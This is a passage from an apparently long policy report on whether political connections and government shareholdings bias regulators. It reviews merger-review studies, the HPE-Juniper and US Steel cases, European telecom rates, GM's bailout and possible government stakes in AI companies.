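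An example with invented numbers shows how bias in choosing which deals to investigate could escape notice. Suppose that companies close to the government make 100 unusual deals and other companies make another 100. Officials investigate 10 deals from the first group and 20 from the second, and stop half of each, so they stop 5 deals by the favoured companies and 10 by the rest. Someone who studied only the investigations would find that officials stopped 50% in each group and conclude that they had been even-handed.

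To detect the difference, a researcher needs a list of all the deals, including those that officials ignored. The agencies have filings for transactions that companies must notify, but there is no official register of licence-and-hire deals or computing partnerships. A researcher would have to compile a list of those from press reports, which tend to cover the largest deals and the best-known companies.

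## Evidence that political connections change merger outcomes

Ordinary American mergers can be listed almost completely, unlike licence-and-hire deals, because most deals above the filing threshold leave some record, such as a notice of early termination, a court filing or a sentence in a report to shareholders. Two teams of researchers have used these records to test whether companies with connections in Congress or large lobbying budgets get better treatment. Two recent cases show in more detail how political access works.

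### Companies with a friend on the committee

Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017), in *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, studied 1,013 US mergers from 1998 to 2010 to see whether reviews went better for companies based in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate Judiciary Committee. In each merger, a listed American company bought all of another, and the deal was large enough to need a filing.

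Those two committees oversee the antitrust agencies. Their members cannot tell a reviewer what to decide, but they can hold hearings, recommend a smaller budget and pressure an agency's leaders. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, described how members of a committee overseeing his agency pressed him with telephone calls, letters, hearings and threats to the agency's funding.

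The researchers measured a company's connections by adding up the years that its own senators and House member had served on the committees. Foot Locker, which made an acquisition in 2007, had its headquarters in New York's 8th congressional district. Senator Charles Schumer had served nine years on the Senate committee and the district's congressman, Jerrold Nadler, had served eight on the House committee, so Foot Locker scored 17. Anthony Weiner also sat on the House committee, but his years did not count because he represented the neighbouring district.

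They then ranked each review by how much trouble it gave the companies. The agencies granted early termination in 479 cases, cleared another 480 deals later without conditions, imposed conditions on 48, and sued to block six. Since about 95% of the deals were cleared without conditions, much of what the study measures is whether that clearance came early.

The researchers controlled for deal value, industry concentration, the companies' market share, their direct lobbying of the agencies, and fixed differences between states, industries and years. Connections made no detectable difference in the 466 deals that were unlikely to worry a regulator. They mattered in the other 547, in which the companies sold competing products or belonged to closely linked industries, such as those of suppliers and their customers. In those deals, an extra 11.5 years of committee service by politicians connected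 to the buyer (one standard deviation) raised the probability of early termination by 12.1% and shortened the review by 5.8 days. A one-standard-deviation increase for the target lowered the probability by 8.1% and lengthened the review by 3.6 days.

The 12.1% is probably a proportional increase. About 47% of all deals in the sample received early termination, so a deal with average odds would go from 47% to about 53%. The regression results do not support an increase of 12.1 percentage points, which would be about twice as large.

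The 5.8-day figure looks like an arithmetic error. The researchers measured review time in logarithms, which keeps a few very long reviews from dominating the results. Each year of committee service lowered the natural logarithm of the number of days by 0.017, so 11.47 years lowered it by 0.195. Because e^−0.195 is about 0.82, the review would be about 18% shorter, a saving of about 25 days on the average review of 139 days. The paper instead reports 4.2%, or 5.8 days, which equals 0.195 divided by 4.63, the average of the logarithm itself. The paper's other estimates of days gained or lost through committee connections fit the same mistaken calculation. Mehta and colleagues suggested that the saving was so small because regulators might delay an announcement to look thorough, but the saving may not have been small.

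### Friendly and hostile takeovers

There are two possible explanations for why a connected target would fare worse. Its local representative might resist any sale because mergers tend to cost jobs at the company being bought. Or the representative might help the company get what it wants, which is quick approval if it has agreed to a takeover and a long, difficult review if it is fighting off an unwelcome bidder. If representatives were trying to prevent job losses, they would obstruct both kinds of deal.

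The researchers found opposite results for the two kinds. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in committee service among deals likely to worry a regulator. The last column gives the change in review time, recalculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Connected company | Chance of early termination | Review time as stated | Review time recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, all deals | 12.1% higher | 5.8 days shorter | 18% shorter |
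| Target, all deals | 8.1% lower | 3.6 days longer | 13% longer |
| Buyer, hostile bid | 19.3% higher | 7.6 days shorter | 22% shorter |
| Target, hostile bid | 14.1% lower | 13 days longer | 56% longer |
| Buyer, friendly deal | 1.1% higher (not statistically significant) | 6 days shorter | 18% shorter |
| Target, friendly deal | 3.9% higher | 13 days shorter | 35% shorter |

A connected target gets a slower, harsher review when it opposes the bid and a faster, easier one when it has agreed to it. This pattern fits the second explanation much better than the first. A connected buyer, which always wants approval, gains or at least does not lose in both cases.

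The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions. Only 126 of the deals likely to worry regulators were hostile, and the statistical model has to estimate separate effects for states, years and industries from them. The researchers also counted a deal as hostile whenever their database did not label it friendly, which makes a quarter of the whole sample hostile and probably includes many bids that the target had no opinion on. Some of the working paper's results are inconsistent. It counts 547 deals likely to worry a regulator in the main analysis but 481 once they are split into hostile and friendly. Two passages in the text reverse the direction of the effects on early termination shown in the regression results, which the table above follows. It is also hard to see how connected targets could have slower reviews overall when their reviews were faster in friendly deals,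 which outnumber hostile ones by almost three to one.

### Did the connections cause the difference?

Companies in some states might do well in merger reviews for reasons unrelated to Congress, so the researchers looked at what happened when a committee member left. Of the 54 departures in the period, they set aside 29, including election defeats and retirements, because a failing local economy could cost a politician an election and also affect how regulators treat a struggling local company. They kept the departures of 23 members who moved to another committee and two who left because of illness or death.

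They then compared 252 mergers involving companies that had lost a representative with 190 similar mergers whose buyers had kept theirs, over the two years before and after each departure. Reviews in the two groups had moved in parallel before the departures, but afterwards became slower and less favourable for the companies that had lost their representative. The effect was clear when the departing member was senior, but the researchers could not detect one when the member was junior. For deals likely to worry a regulator, reviews became about 13% longer relative to the comparison group.

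This is the strongest part of the study because it compares the same companies' home districts with and without a sympathetic member on the committee, and the effect appears where influence should be greatest. But the study covers only 25 departures in 17 states, and the effect on review outcomes across all departures was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. Members also choose when to ask for a transfer, so the departures are not random, though members probably don't time them to suit a local company's merger.

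In a second test, the researchers replaced the judiciary committees with other powerful ones, such as those for appropriations, armed services and tax, and found no effect. If companies did well merely because they came from states with influential politicians, those committees should have shown an effect too. The test is somewhat weaker than it seems because the supposedly unrelated committees included the commerce committees of both chambers, which have authority over the FTC, and the Senate's holds the confirmation hearings for FTC commissioners. The researchers combined all these committees into one measure, so a modest effect from one or two of them would have been easy to miss.

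They also found no effect for the committees that control spending, although their theory treats Congress's control of agency budgets as one of its main ways to influence regulators. Contact between committee staff and regulators may matter more than money. The researchers also point out that officials could produce the same pattern without any pressure, by guessing what a committee member wants and acting on the guess. They did not examine whether connected companies' mergers turned out worse for customers, so a regulator who worked faster on a harmless deal because a senator's office had called would look biased in their data.

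The study's sample also leaves out deals that companies abandoned before the review finished, sometimes because regulators had privately told them they would oppose the deal. If such warnings went mainly to unconnected companies, the study understates the advantage of being connected.

Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao published the research in a journal three years later as *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020). The abstract keeps the central finding and both tests of causation but contains no effect sizes, so the 12.1% and the 5.8 days come from the working paper, and the peer-reviewed estimates may differ. The researchers traced the influence to lobbying, campaign contributions and former business ties in 2017, but in 2020 they named special interests, the interests of voters and constituents, and ideology. They had also allowed in the working paper that political influence might reduce friction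 and even improve welfare, whereas in the article they conclude that politics interferes with regulators' ability to give independent recommendations on anticompetitive mergers.

### Lobbying and the cost of a second request

Companies cannot choose who represents them on a committee without moving their headquarters, but they can decide how much to spend on lobbying. Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang (2018), in *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying*, studied 370 mergers between listed American companies outside finance, each worth at least $100 million and announced between 2008 and 2014.

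The agencies issued a second request in 62 of those deals, or about 17%, compared with about 2% of all reported transactions in fiscal 2025. The rate was higher mainly because the average deal in the sample was worth $3 billion. Deals with a second request took an average of 237 days from announcement to completion, compared with 98 for the rest. The companies abandoned 19% of the deals with a second request and 6% of the others. The agencies formally challenged only 24 of the 62.

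When a second request became known, the acquirer's shares fell by 2.8% relative to what the wider market's movement predicted, and they had not recovered 20 trading days later. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $280 million. The acquirers in the study spent an average of about $3 million on lobbying, on all subjects, in the year before a deal. That whole budget would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a second request by little more than one percentage point. This explains why a company would try to lobby its way out of a second request, but it doesn't show that lobbying works.

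The study found that acquirers that spent more on lobbying tended to get more favourable outcomes. Unlike Mehta and colleagues, the researchers had no outside event, such as a senator's departure, that changed lobbying for reasons unrelated to the merger, and companies choose their own spending. Large companies lobby more, and they may also hire better lawyers, have more experience of merger reviews or avoid deals that would alarm the agencies. Any of these could improve a company's results even if no lobbyist influenced a decision. Fidrmuc and colleagues found that extra spending just before a deal mattered less than companies' long-term lobbying habits, which is where unmeasured differences between companies would show up.

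The bias could also make lobbying look less effective than it is, because companies that expect trouble may lobby harder. Mehta and colleagues found that, in hostile takeovers likely to worry regulators, an extra $198,000 of lobbying by the buyer was associated with a 19.6% higher probability of early termination. Their estimate has the same problem, because the companies chose how much to spend when they already knew what kind of deal they had.

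Share prices offer indirect support for the idea that lobbying helps. The share-price reaction to a deal announcement was 1.3 percentage points more favourable for each standard deviation of extra lobbying spending by the company. This held only for deals with more serious antitrust concerns and only for companies whose shareholders had strong control over the managers. Investors seem to think that lobbying helps, at least in difficult mergers, but they could be wrong, or they could be responding to something else that companies that lobby heavily have in common.

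### The Juniper settlement

The record of one recent case shows who talked to whom before a decision, which statistics do not. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a maker of computing and network equipment, agreed to buy its competitor Juniper Networks for $14 billion. A year later the DOJ sued to stop the deal. HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and together with the leader, Cisco, they had more than 70% of the market. Even by HPE's own figures, the merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 331 points to 3,364, well past the level at which the agencies presume a merger unlawful.

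*Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of what followed, based on documents and testimony that a group of states obtained. According to Judge P. Casey Pitts, neither the government nor HPE seriously disputed the states' account.

In January 2025 HPE hired three men with connections to the new administration. William Levi had been chief of staff to the attorney general in President Trump's first term, and after the 2024 election he recommended candidates for top jobs at the Justice Department. Mike Davis was an old friend of Gail Slater, who was about to take over the Antitrust Division. He had applauded the government's lawsuit against HPE on social media before he began advocating for the company. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the vice president and the director of the CIA.

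HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor, but Slater's staff wanted it to sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE also proposed an "Invest in America" plan to spend more than $70 billion in the United States over five years, which had nothing to do with wireless networks. Slater's deputy, Roger Alford, testified that Slater told him Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. This is second-hand testimony about a private telephone call. By Alford's account, Slater said at a meeting on 5 June that she did not want to deal with HPE's lobbyists any more.

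HPE then bypassed her and approached Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, and Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general, who took over the negotiations. On about 25 June, HPE's lawyers told the Antitrust Division's staff, who were still preparing for trial, that the two sides had a deal. HPE also drafted the statement in which the government has to explain a settlement's effect on competition. Alford's colleague William Rinner testified that the department's only significant change to it was to delete a promise about prices.

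Under the settlement, HPE had to license the software and sell Instant On, a line of wireless equipment for smaller businesses. The states' expert put Instant On's share of the relevant market at 0.1%. The final version left out the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices for 12 months. The following month the department fired Alford and Rinner, citing insubordination. Alford says the firings were punishment for objecting, and has said publicly that "cases are being resolved based on political connections, not the legal merits". Slater resigned in February 2026.

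HPE and the department give a different account. HPE says it went to senior officials out of frustration because the Antitrust Division kept changing its mind about whether it needed a divestiture. HPE argued that selling the wireless business was technically impractical because it was entangled with the rest of the company. It also argued that a stronger rival to Cisco would be good for competition and national security, and intelligence officials supported it. HPE says the settlement contained no side deal. The government's case also had a weak point. The merged company's share, about 27%, fell below the 30% at which the Supreme Court has presumed a merger unlawful, and the department's staff may have advised against suing. At a March hearing before the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), a department lawyer called the states' campaign "a political diversion".

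Judge Pitts had to review the settlement under the Tunney Act of 1974. Congress passed it after the Nixon administration settled a case against the conglomerate ITT amid accusations that the company had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. The act requires the companies to disclose their contacts with officials about a settlement, the department to describe the alternatives it considered, and a judge to decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. Pitts found that both sides had broken the rules. HPE had failed to report conversations that Schwartz and one of its own executives had with officials at the department, the CIA and other agencies. The department had named a full trial as the only alternative it had considered, although it had itself proposed much larger divestitures.

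The judge approved the settlement anyway, on 12 August 2026. He reasoned that the states' investigation had by then filled the gaps in disclosure and that the law did not let him reject a settlement only because of how officials had reached it. He agreed that the merger might well lessen competition and that a wider divestiture would probably protect it better, but he couldn't order a divestiture that HPE refused. If he rejected the settlement, the government might lose at trial or drop the case, which the Act lets it do without a judge's permission, so he considered a small remedy better than none.

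California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the court had acted under duress after the administration threatened to dismiss the case (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*). Judge Pitts wrote only that there was "at least a reasonable chance" of a dismissal. HPE said it was gratified (Cooney, 2026, *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*). Lawyers quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the Tunney Act could still do what Congress had wanted.

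The case shows that people with political access moved a decision from the specialists to senior officials, who accepted terms that the specialists had rejected. It is less clear that the review involved a conflict of interest in the strict sense, because the record does not show that any official received money, campaign support or a job in return. HPE offered an investment plan that had political value, but the department left it out of the settlement. Senior officials may also overrule their staff for honest reasons, and there was a real risk of losing at trial. But the secrecy, the firings and the disclosure failures are hard to explain as an ordinary disagreement about litigation risk.

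All this came out only because of a lawsuit, a settlement and a group of determined states. If the department had let the waiting period expire in 2024, a judge would have had no settlement to examine. The Tunney Act does not apply to FTC settlements, so similar events at that agency might never have become public.

### The golden share in US Steel

In the second case, the government approved the deal on the condition that it kept a permanent power over one of the companies. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14.9 billion. The main obstacle was a national-security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments that examines foreign purchases and can refer them to the president.

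Both presidents who ruled on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel had a political stake in it. President Biden came out against the deal in 2024, an election year, and the steelworkers' union, which also opposed it, endorsed him. He prohibited the purchase in January 2025, and the companies sued, alleging that he had traded the decision for the union's support. His administration said he was protecting the country's steel supply. President Trump had also campaigned against the sale, but he allowed it in June 2025 under a national-security agreement that required $11 billion of investment and gave the government a golden share, with vetoes over certain company decisions.

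With that share the president can stop US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing its name, shifting production or jobs abroad, or cutting the promised investment. The share also restricts plant closures. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is in office, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The share pays no dividend, so the Treasury does not gain when US Steel's profits rise.

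The administration presented the arrangement as a way to let in Japanese money while keeping an essential industry under American control, at no cost to taxpayers. Defenders can add that Nippon Steel freely accepted the terms when the alternative was a prohibition, and that other governments have long used golden shares in strategic companies. Critics object that a president can now interfere in ordinary business decisions, and that future buyers will expect to make similar concessions. The government soon used its leverage. In September 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City, Illinois, plant after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, objected. Keeping the plant busy may serve national security, but it also benefits a politician who has promised to save steel jobs.

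Outsiders cannot separate those motives because the legal test is so broad. A competition reviewer who demanded a veto over plant closures would plainly exceed their authority under the Clayton Act, but "national security" can cover almost anything a steel mill does. The national security statute also bars courts from reviewing the president's findings. Trump's change of mind fits both the official explanation, that the agreement removed the danger, and the critics' explanation, that the companies had to give something in return for approval.

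### From influence to ownership

Both statistical studies concern legislators and lobbyists, so neither shows what happens when the state itself would profit from a merger. The effects they measure are moderate. Most connected companies would have won approval anyway, and their gain was often a quicker clearance. A president whose Treasury owned shares in a merging company might have more influence than a committee member, because he could dismiss the officials who decide, while a committee member has to work through officials who answer to someone else. Such dismissals were harder in the years the studies cover, at least at the FTC. The president's motive might be weaker, though, since the profit would go to the Treasury, while a senator's help for a local employer can bring votes and donations.

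A merger of two frontier AI developers would resemble the deals in which connections affected the outcome, because the companies compete directly. It would most likely also be friendly, giving both companies' representatives reason to push for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco and have the same two senators. If the pattern from 1998 to 2010 still holds, those ties could help a merger between them. The shared ties would probably not explain why officials might favour one company over the other, but a government stake in only one of them could. Research on companies that governments both own and regulate is closer to that situation.

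## What happens when governments regulate companies they own

In the late 1990s most European governments still owned all or part of the national telephone company, and European law was requiring them to open the market to private rivals. A rival's customers needed to call people on the old network, so the rival had to pay the incumbent an interconnection rate, a charge for each minute of those calls. A high rate made money for the incumbent's shareholders, including the state, and could put a new company out of business. National regulators had the final say on the rate, so a government could raise the value of its own shares by pressuring its regulator to keep the rate high.

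### Telephone charges in Europe

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, looked for signs of this in data from 1997 to 2003 for the 15 countries then in the EU. They compared the local rate in each country and year with the state's share of the incumbent, which in 2003 ranged from zero in Britain to 100% in Luxembourg.

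EU law required rates to reflect costs, but experts disagreed about how to calculate those costs and what return on capital to allow. A regulator could settle these questions in the incumbent's favour without visibly breaking a rule, much as a merger reviewer can when defining a market. Cost differences also explain little of the variation in rates. A telephone network is cheaper to run where people live close together, yet in 2003 the Netherlands, the most densely populated country in the sample, had a higher rate than Sweden, one of the least densely populated.

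The researchers also scored each regulator's independence, giving up to one point for each of 12 formal features, such as fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, funding from industry fees instead of the government's budget, and a role for parliament in appointments. Scores ranged from 1.5 to 10.25 and averaged about 6.5.

In their preferred estimate, state ownership raised the rate, in eurocents per minute, by

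s × (2.618 − 0.344 × I)

where s is the state's share of the company, from 0 to 1, and I is the regulator's independence score. Under a regulator of average independence, a wholly state-owned incumbent therefore received about 0.38 eurocents a minute more than a wholly private one. The average rate was 1.07 eurocents, so the difference is large. A simpler statistical method put it at 0.46. Each extra point of independence took away 0.34 eurocents, so a single additional safeguard would have removed most of the average advantage.

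When the state owned no shares, the regulator's independence made no detectable difference to the rate. If independent regulators had preferred low rates in general, they would have pushed down the rates of private incumbents too. Independence seems to have mattered only where the government had money to gain. Governments that planned to sell their shares had a particular reason to want high rates, since a profitable incumbent would sell for more. Michael Beesley, an economist who advised on opening the British market, reportedly said that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization".

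The study's 101 observations come from only fifteen countries, and rates did not change every year, so they contain less information than 101 independent observations would. Estimates using only the first and last years were similar in size but less certain. A bigger problem is that governments chose whether to sell. A government that believed in competition might have sold its shares and also pressed for low rates, which would make state-owned incumbents look favoured even if they were not.

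The researchers tried to correct for a similar problem with the independence scores, but not for the one with ownership. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high thirds and used these ranks to predict the scores. The ranks come from the scores themselves, so this probably leaves much of the problem in place. Comparing each country only with itself over time would have been a cleaner test, but too little changed within countries to estimate many of the effects that way.

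An earlier study by Bauer compared the same 15 countries in a single year, 2000. He too found higher rates where the state owned more of the incumbent, but no benefit from independent regulators, though 15 observations may have been too few to show one.

The independence score also reflects only formal rules. Britain scored 5.75, below average, although most experts considered its telecoms regulator the model of independence in the EU. The FTC would still get the point for fixed terms, even though the president can now dismiss its commissioners at will.

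Private companies influence their regulators as well, so a private incumbent is not a neutral benchmark. Cambini, Rondi and Spiegel (2010), in *Capital Structure and Regulation*, found that among listed European utilities, privately controlled companies under independent regulators tended to carry more debt, and that this debt raised the prices their regulators allowed. Their explanation is that private companies borrow strategically, because a regulator will hesitate to push a heavily indebted company towards bankruptcy. The 0.38 eurocents may therefore measure how much more a state-owned incumbent gained than a private one that had its own ways of winning favourable prices.

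### Fines for public power plants and waterworks

A regulator may also go easy on a public body for reasons unrelated to money. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same job under the same American environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

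"When Governments Regulate Governments", by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, predicted that public facilities would break the rules more often than private ones and that regulators would punish them less. A town that needs better filters has to persuade politicians and voters to pay for them, while a private company can often pass the cost on to its customers. Fining a town's waterworks takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close the waterworks. Officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants, and public bodies can appeal to political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam by law.

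The table shows the differences after the researchers controlled for factors such as a facility's size, its record and local poverty. The last three rows cover only facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air: any violation during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Clean air: serious violation during the year | 20% more likely | Yes |
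| Drinking water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water: failures to test or report | 29% more | Yes |
| Clean air: any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
| Clean air: financial penalty | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Drinking water: formal enforcement | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently, where only the result for financial penalties is clear. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking-water result counts too, because their data cover almost every utility of that size. But even in a complete list of decisions, individual decisions can depend on chance. If ownership made no difference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 18% of the time.

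The higher rate of violations at publicly owned facilities is also less certain outside the industries Konisky and Teodoro chose. When they included every large source of air pollution, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's results show several differences. A lower rate of fines doesn't prove bias either, because the law sometimes limits the penalties a regulator can impose on a public body, and a regulator could reasonably decide that fining taxpayers is pointless.

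### General Motors

General Motors went bankrupt in June 2009, and the US Treasury exchanged most of its loans to the carmaker for 60.8% of the company that emerged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, the other owners were a health care fund for retired union members, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old company's bondholders.

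The U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009) sets out four principles for managing the government's stake in General Motors. The government would sell as soon as practicable. It could impose conditions at the start, but afterwards it would stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the board. It would vote only on core matters, such as electing directors and major transactions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the same principles covered the government's holdings in the insurer AIG, the bank Citigroup and the carmaker Chrysler.

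All four principles concern the Treasury's conduct as an owner and do not cover how tax officials, safety regulators or antitrust agencies should treat the company. If GM had agreed to buy a competitor, the exception for major transactions would have let the Treasury vote for the deal as majority shareholder while the Justice Department was reviewing it.

The Treasury did not run GM, but it was more than a financial investor. GM had to make its best commercially reasonable efforts to keep American production at 90% or more of the level in its business plan, according to the GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009). Chrysler had a similar obligation, although the Treasury owned only 9.85% of it. These conditions came from the loan agreements, so the government's influence over Chrysler did not depend on the size of its stake. Treasury officials said they would not use the stakes to pursue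 social policy. The GAO thought the conditions showed how hard it would be to balance the government's roles.

The clearest evidence of favourable treatment concerns tax. GM had $45 billion in past losses that it could deduct from future taxable profits. Section 382 of the tax code limits the use of such losses when a company changes hands. Ramseyer and Rasmusen, in *Can the Treasury Exempt Its Own Companies from Tax?*, explain that a sale of the Treasury's shares would have triggered the limit, so investors would have paid much less for them. The Treasury then issued notices that suspended the limit for shares it owned. TaxProf Blog's *The $45 Billion Tax Bailout of GM* (2012), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the notices also applied to AIG and Citigroup and that Ramseyer and Rasmusen valued the benefit to GM at $18 billion.

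The economist Efraim Benmelech said the Treasury "wore two hats", as shareholder and regulator (Benmelech, in *Can the Treasury Exempt its Own Companies from Tax?*). The Treasury defended its position in *Just the Facts*, explaining that the rule exists to stop profitable companies from buying failing ones for their tax losses. A government rescue is not such a scheme. But the exemption depended on who held the shares, so a carmaker with identical losses and a private rescuer would not have received it.

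If the $18 billion estimate is right and the share price fully reflected it, the Treasury gave up $18 billion in future tax and gained about $11 billion as a shareholder, while the other owners received the remaining $7 billion. The government as a whole therefore lost money, but the notices made the rescue look cheaper because the public could see the share proceeds more easily than the missing tax. When the Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, it had recovered $10.4 billion less than it had put in. Without the notices, the reported loss would probably have been larger.

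The evidence on safety regulation is weaker. In 2014 GM began recalling millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the air bags. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center, a critic of the GM bailout, asked Congress to examine whether government ownership had affected the failure to deal with the defect.

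The timing counts against that explanation for the early failures. The safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received data about the switch as early as 2003. In June 2007 GM gave it a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash, but two staff members missed the connection. That November the agency considered a proposal to investigate the air bags but did not act on it. The Treasury acquired its shares about twenty months later.

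The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) attributes these failures to poor data, weak analysis and a lack of training. After an initial screening that was not thorough, staff set aside about 90% of the roughly 330 complaints that arrived each day. Other companies benefited from the same laxity. One maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required reports of deaths and injuries for almost ten years before the agency opened an investigation. This does not settle what happened while the state owned GM, because NHTSA missed further chances to investigate the switch as new evidence appeared and did not always record why it had decided against an investigation.

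Republicans had raised a similar suspicion about the Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid. According to Kane (2012), a vehicle safety researcher, they asked whether NHTSA had kept a safety investigation of the car quiet to protect the government's investment. Critics also pointed to NHTSA's treatment of Toyota, a GM competitor. The agency fined Toyota more than $30 million for reporting defects too late, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *NHTSA doesn't analyze its recall data to ID worst car manufacturers*. But in 2011 the inspector general found that NHTSA had followed its established procedures when it investigated sudden acceleration in cars made by Toyota and others. Nobody appears to have tested statistically whether GM received gentler treatment than its competitors during the four and a half years of state ownership.

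### What would change with a small, passive stake

The regulators that Konisky and Teodoro studied mostly had no financial stake in the utilities they regulated. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the law. A federal official gains nothing when a town escapes a fine, so any leniency probably came from the difficulty of punishing a fellow public body. In European telecoms, the national government that held shares in a company could also influence its regulator. The regulator's independence made a difference only when the government held shares, which points to a financial motive. Officials may also have felt some loyalty to a company that had long been a public service.

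If a government instead owned 10% of a private company, with no board seat and little use of its votes, the difficulty of punishing a public body would mostly disappear. The company's managers would not need voters' approval to spend money on following the rules, and private owners would bear most of any penalty. A $30 million fine would cost taxpayers $3 million through the government's shares. The same fine on GM would have cost them about $18 million through the Treasury's stake, and on a public utility it would have cost them the full amount.

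A promise to be passive limits what a government does to the company, but the government would still gain when the company's value rises. This financial motive should be weaker when the stake is smaller. By Edwards and Waverman's formula, a 10% stake under a regulator of average independence would raise the telephone rate by about 0.04 eurocents, or less than 4% of the average rate.

That figure is only an extrapolation from a formula that assumes every percentage point of ownership has the same effect. A version that distinguished only between incumbents at least half owned by the state and all others fitted the data almost as well. In that version, with a regulator of average independence, the rate was about 0.13 eurocents higher when the state owned at least half the shares. The data therefore cannot show whether small stakes had any effect, even though seven of the 15 governments held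 between 3.5% and 47% of their incumbents in 2003. The rest of the evidence mostly concerns majority or complete ownership, including the GM case.

The risk of political embarrassment may not shrink in the same way as the government's stake gets smaller. The suspicion about the Volt was partly that officials wanted to protect a car the administration had promoted. A president who has called an investment a success would dislike seeing the company fail, whether the government owned 10% of it or 60%. This could also create a conflict of interest in a merger review.

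Both statistical studies concern rates and penalties, so applying their findings to mergers requires an inference. The telephone study is the better guide, because the regulators it covers had to weigh an incumbent's profits against its rivals' ability to compete, as merger reviewers often do. But those regulators set rates that could be compared across countries, so researchers could see which were unusually high. Large mergers are rarer and differ more from one another, so a similar bias in merger review would be harder to detect.

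## How a government stake in AI companies could tilt a merger decision

By early December 2026, the US government had not announced a stake in any frontier AI developer. It had discussed one with OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies. The government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel and of several quantum-computing and mining companies, and its conduct with those companies gives some idea of how it might behave as part-owner of an AI lab.

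### What Washington has discussed

OpenAI itself suggested public ownership. Its April 2026 policy paper, quoted in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. AI companies and the government would decide together how to fund it. At the start of July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

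OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other labs to donate similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cited a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary, and it reported that a deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress.

President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies and that he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Later that month he said a stake would enrich the American people (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce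 Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-run investment fund. It also reported that officials had decided nothing and that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). No lab has announced an agreement since.

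Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act goes much further. It would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity to a federal fund run by a seven-member commission. The government would get votes and board seats along with the shares, and the fund would make payments to the public. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and estimated that it could pay every American $1,000 a year. About seven in ten respondents to a June survey supported a transfer of this size (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Congress has not passed the bill, and companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality in court.

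### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the Commerce Department turned $8.9 billion of grants that Intel had already won into 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake in the company. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and that it would vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

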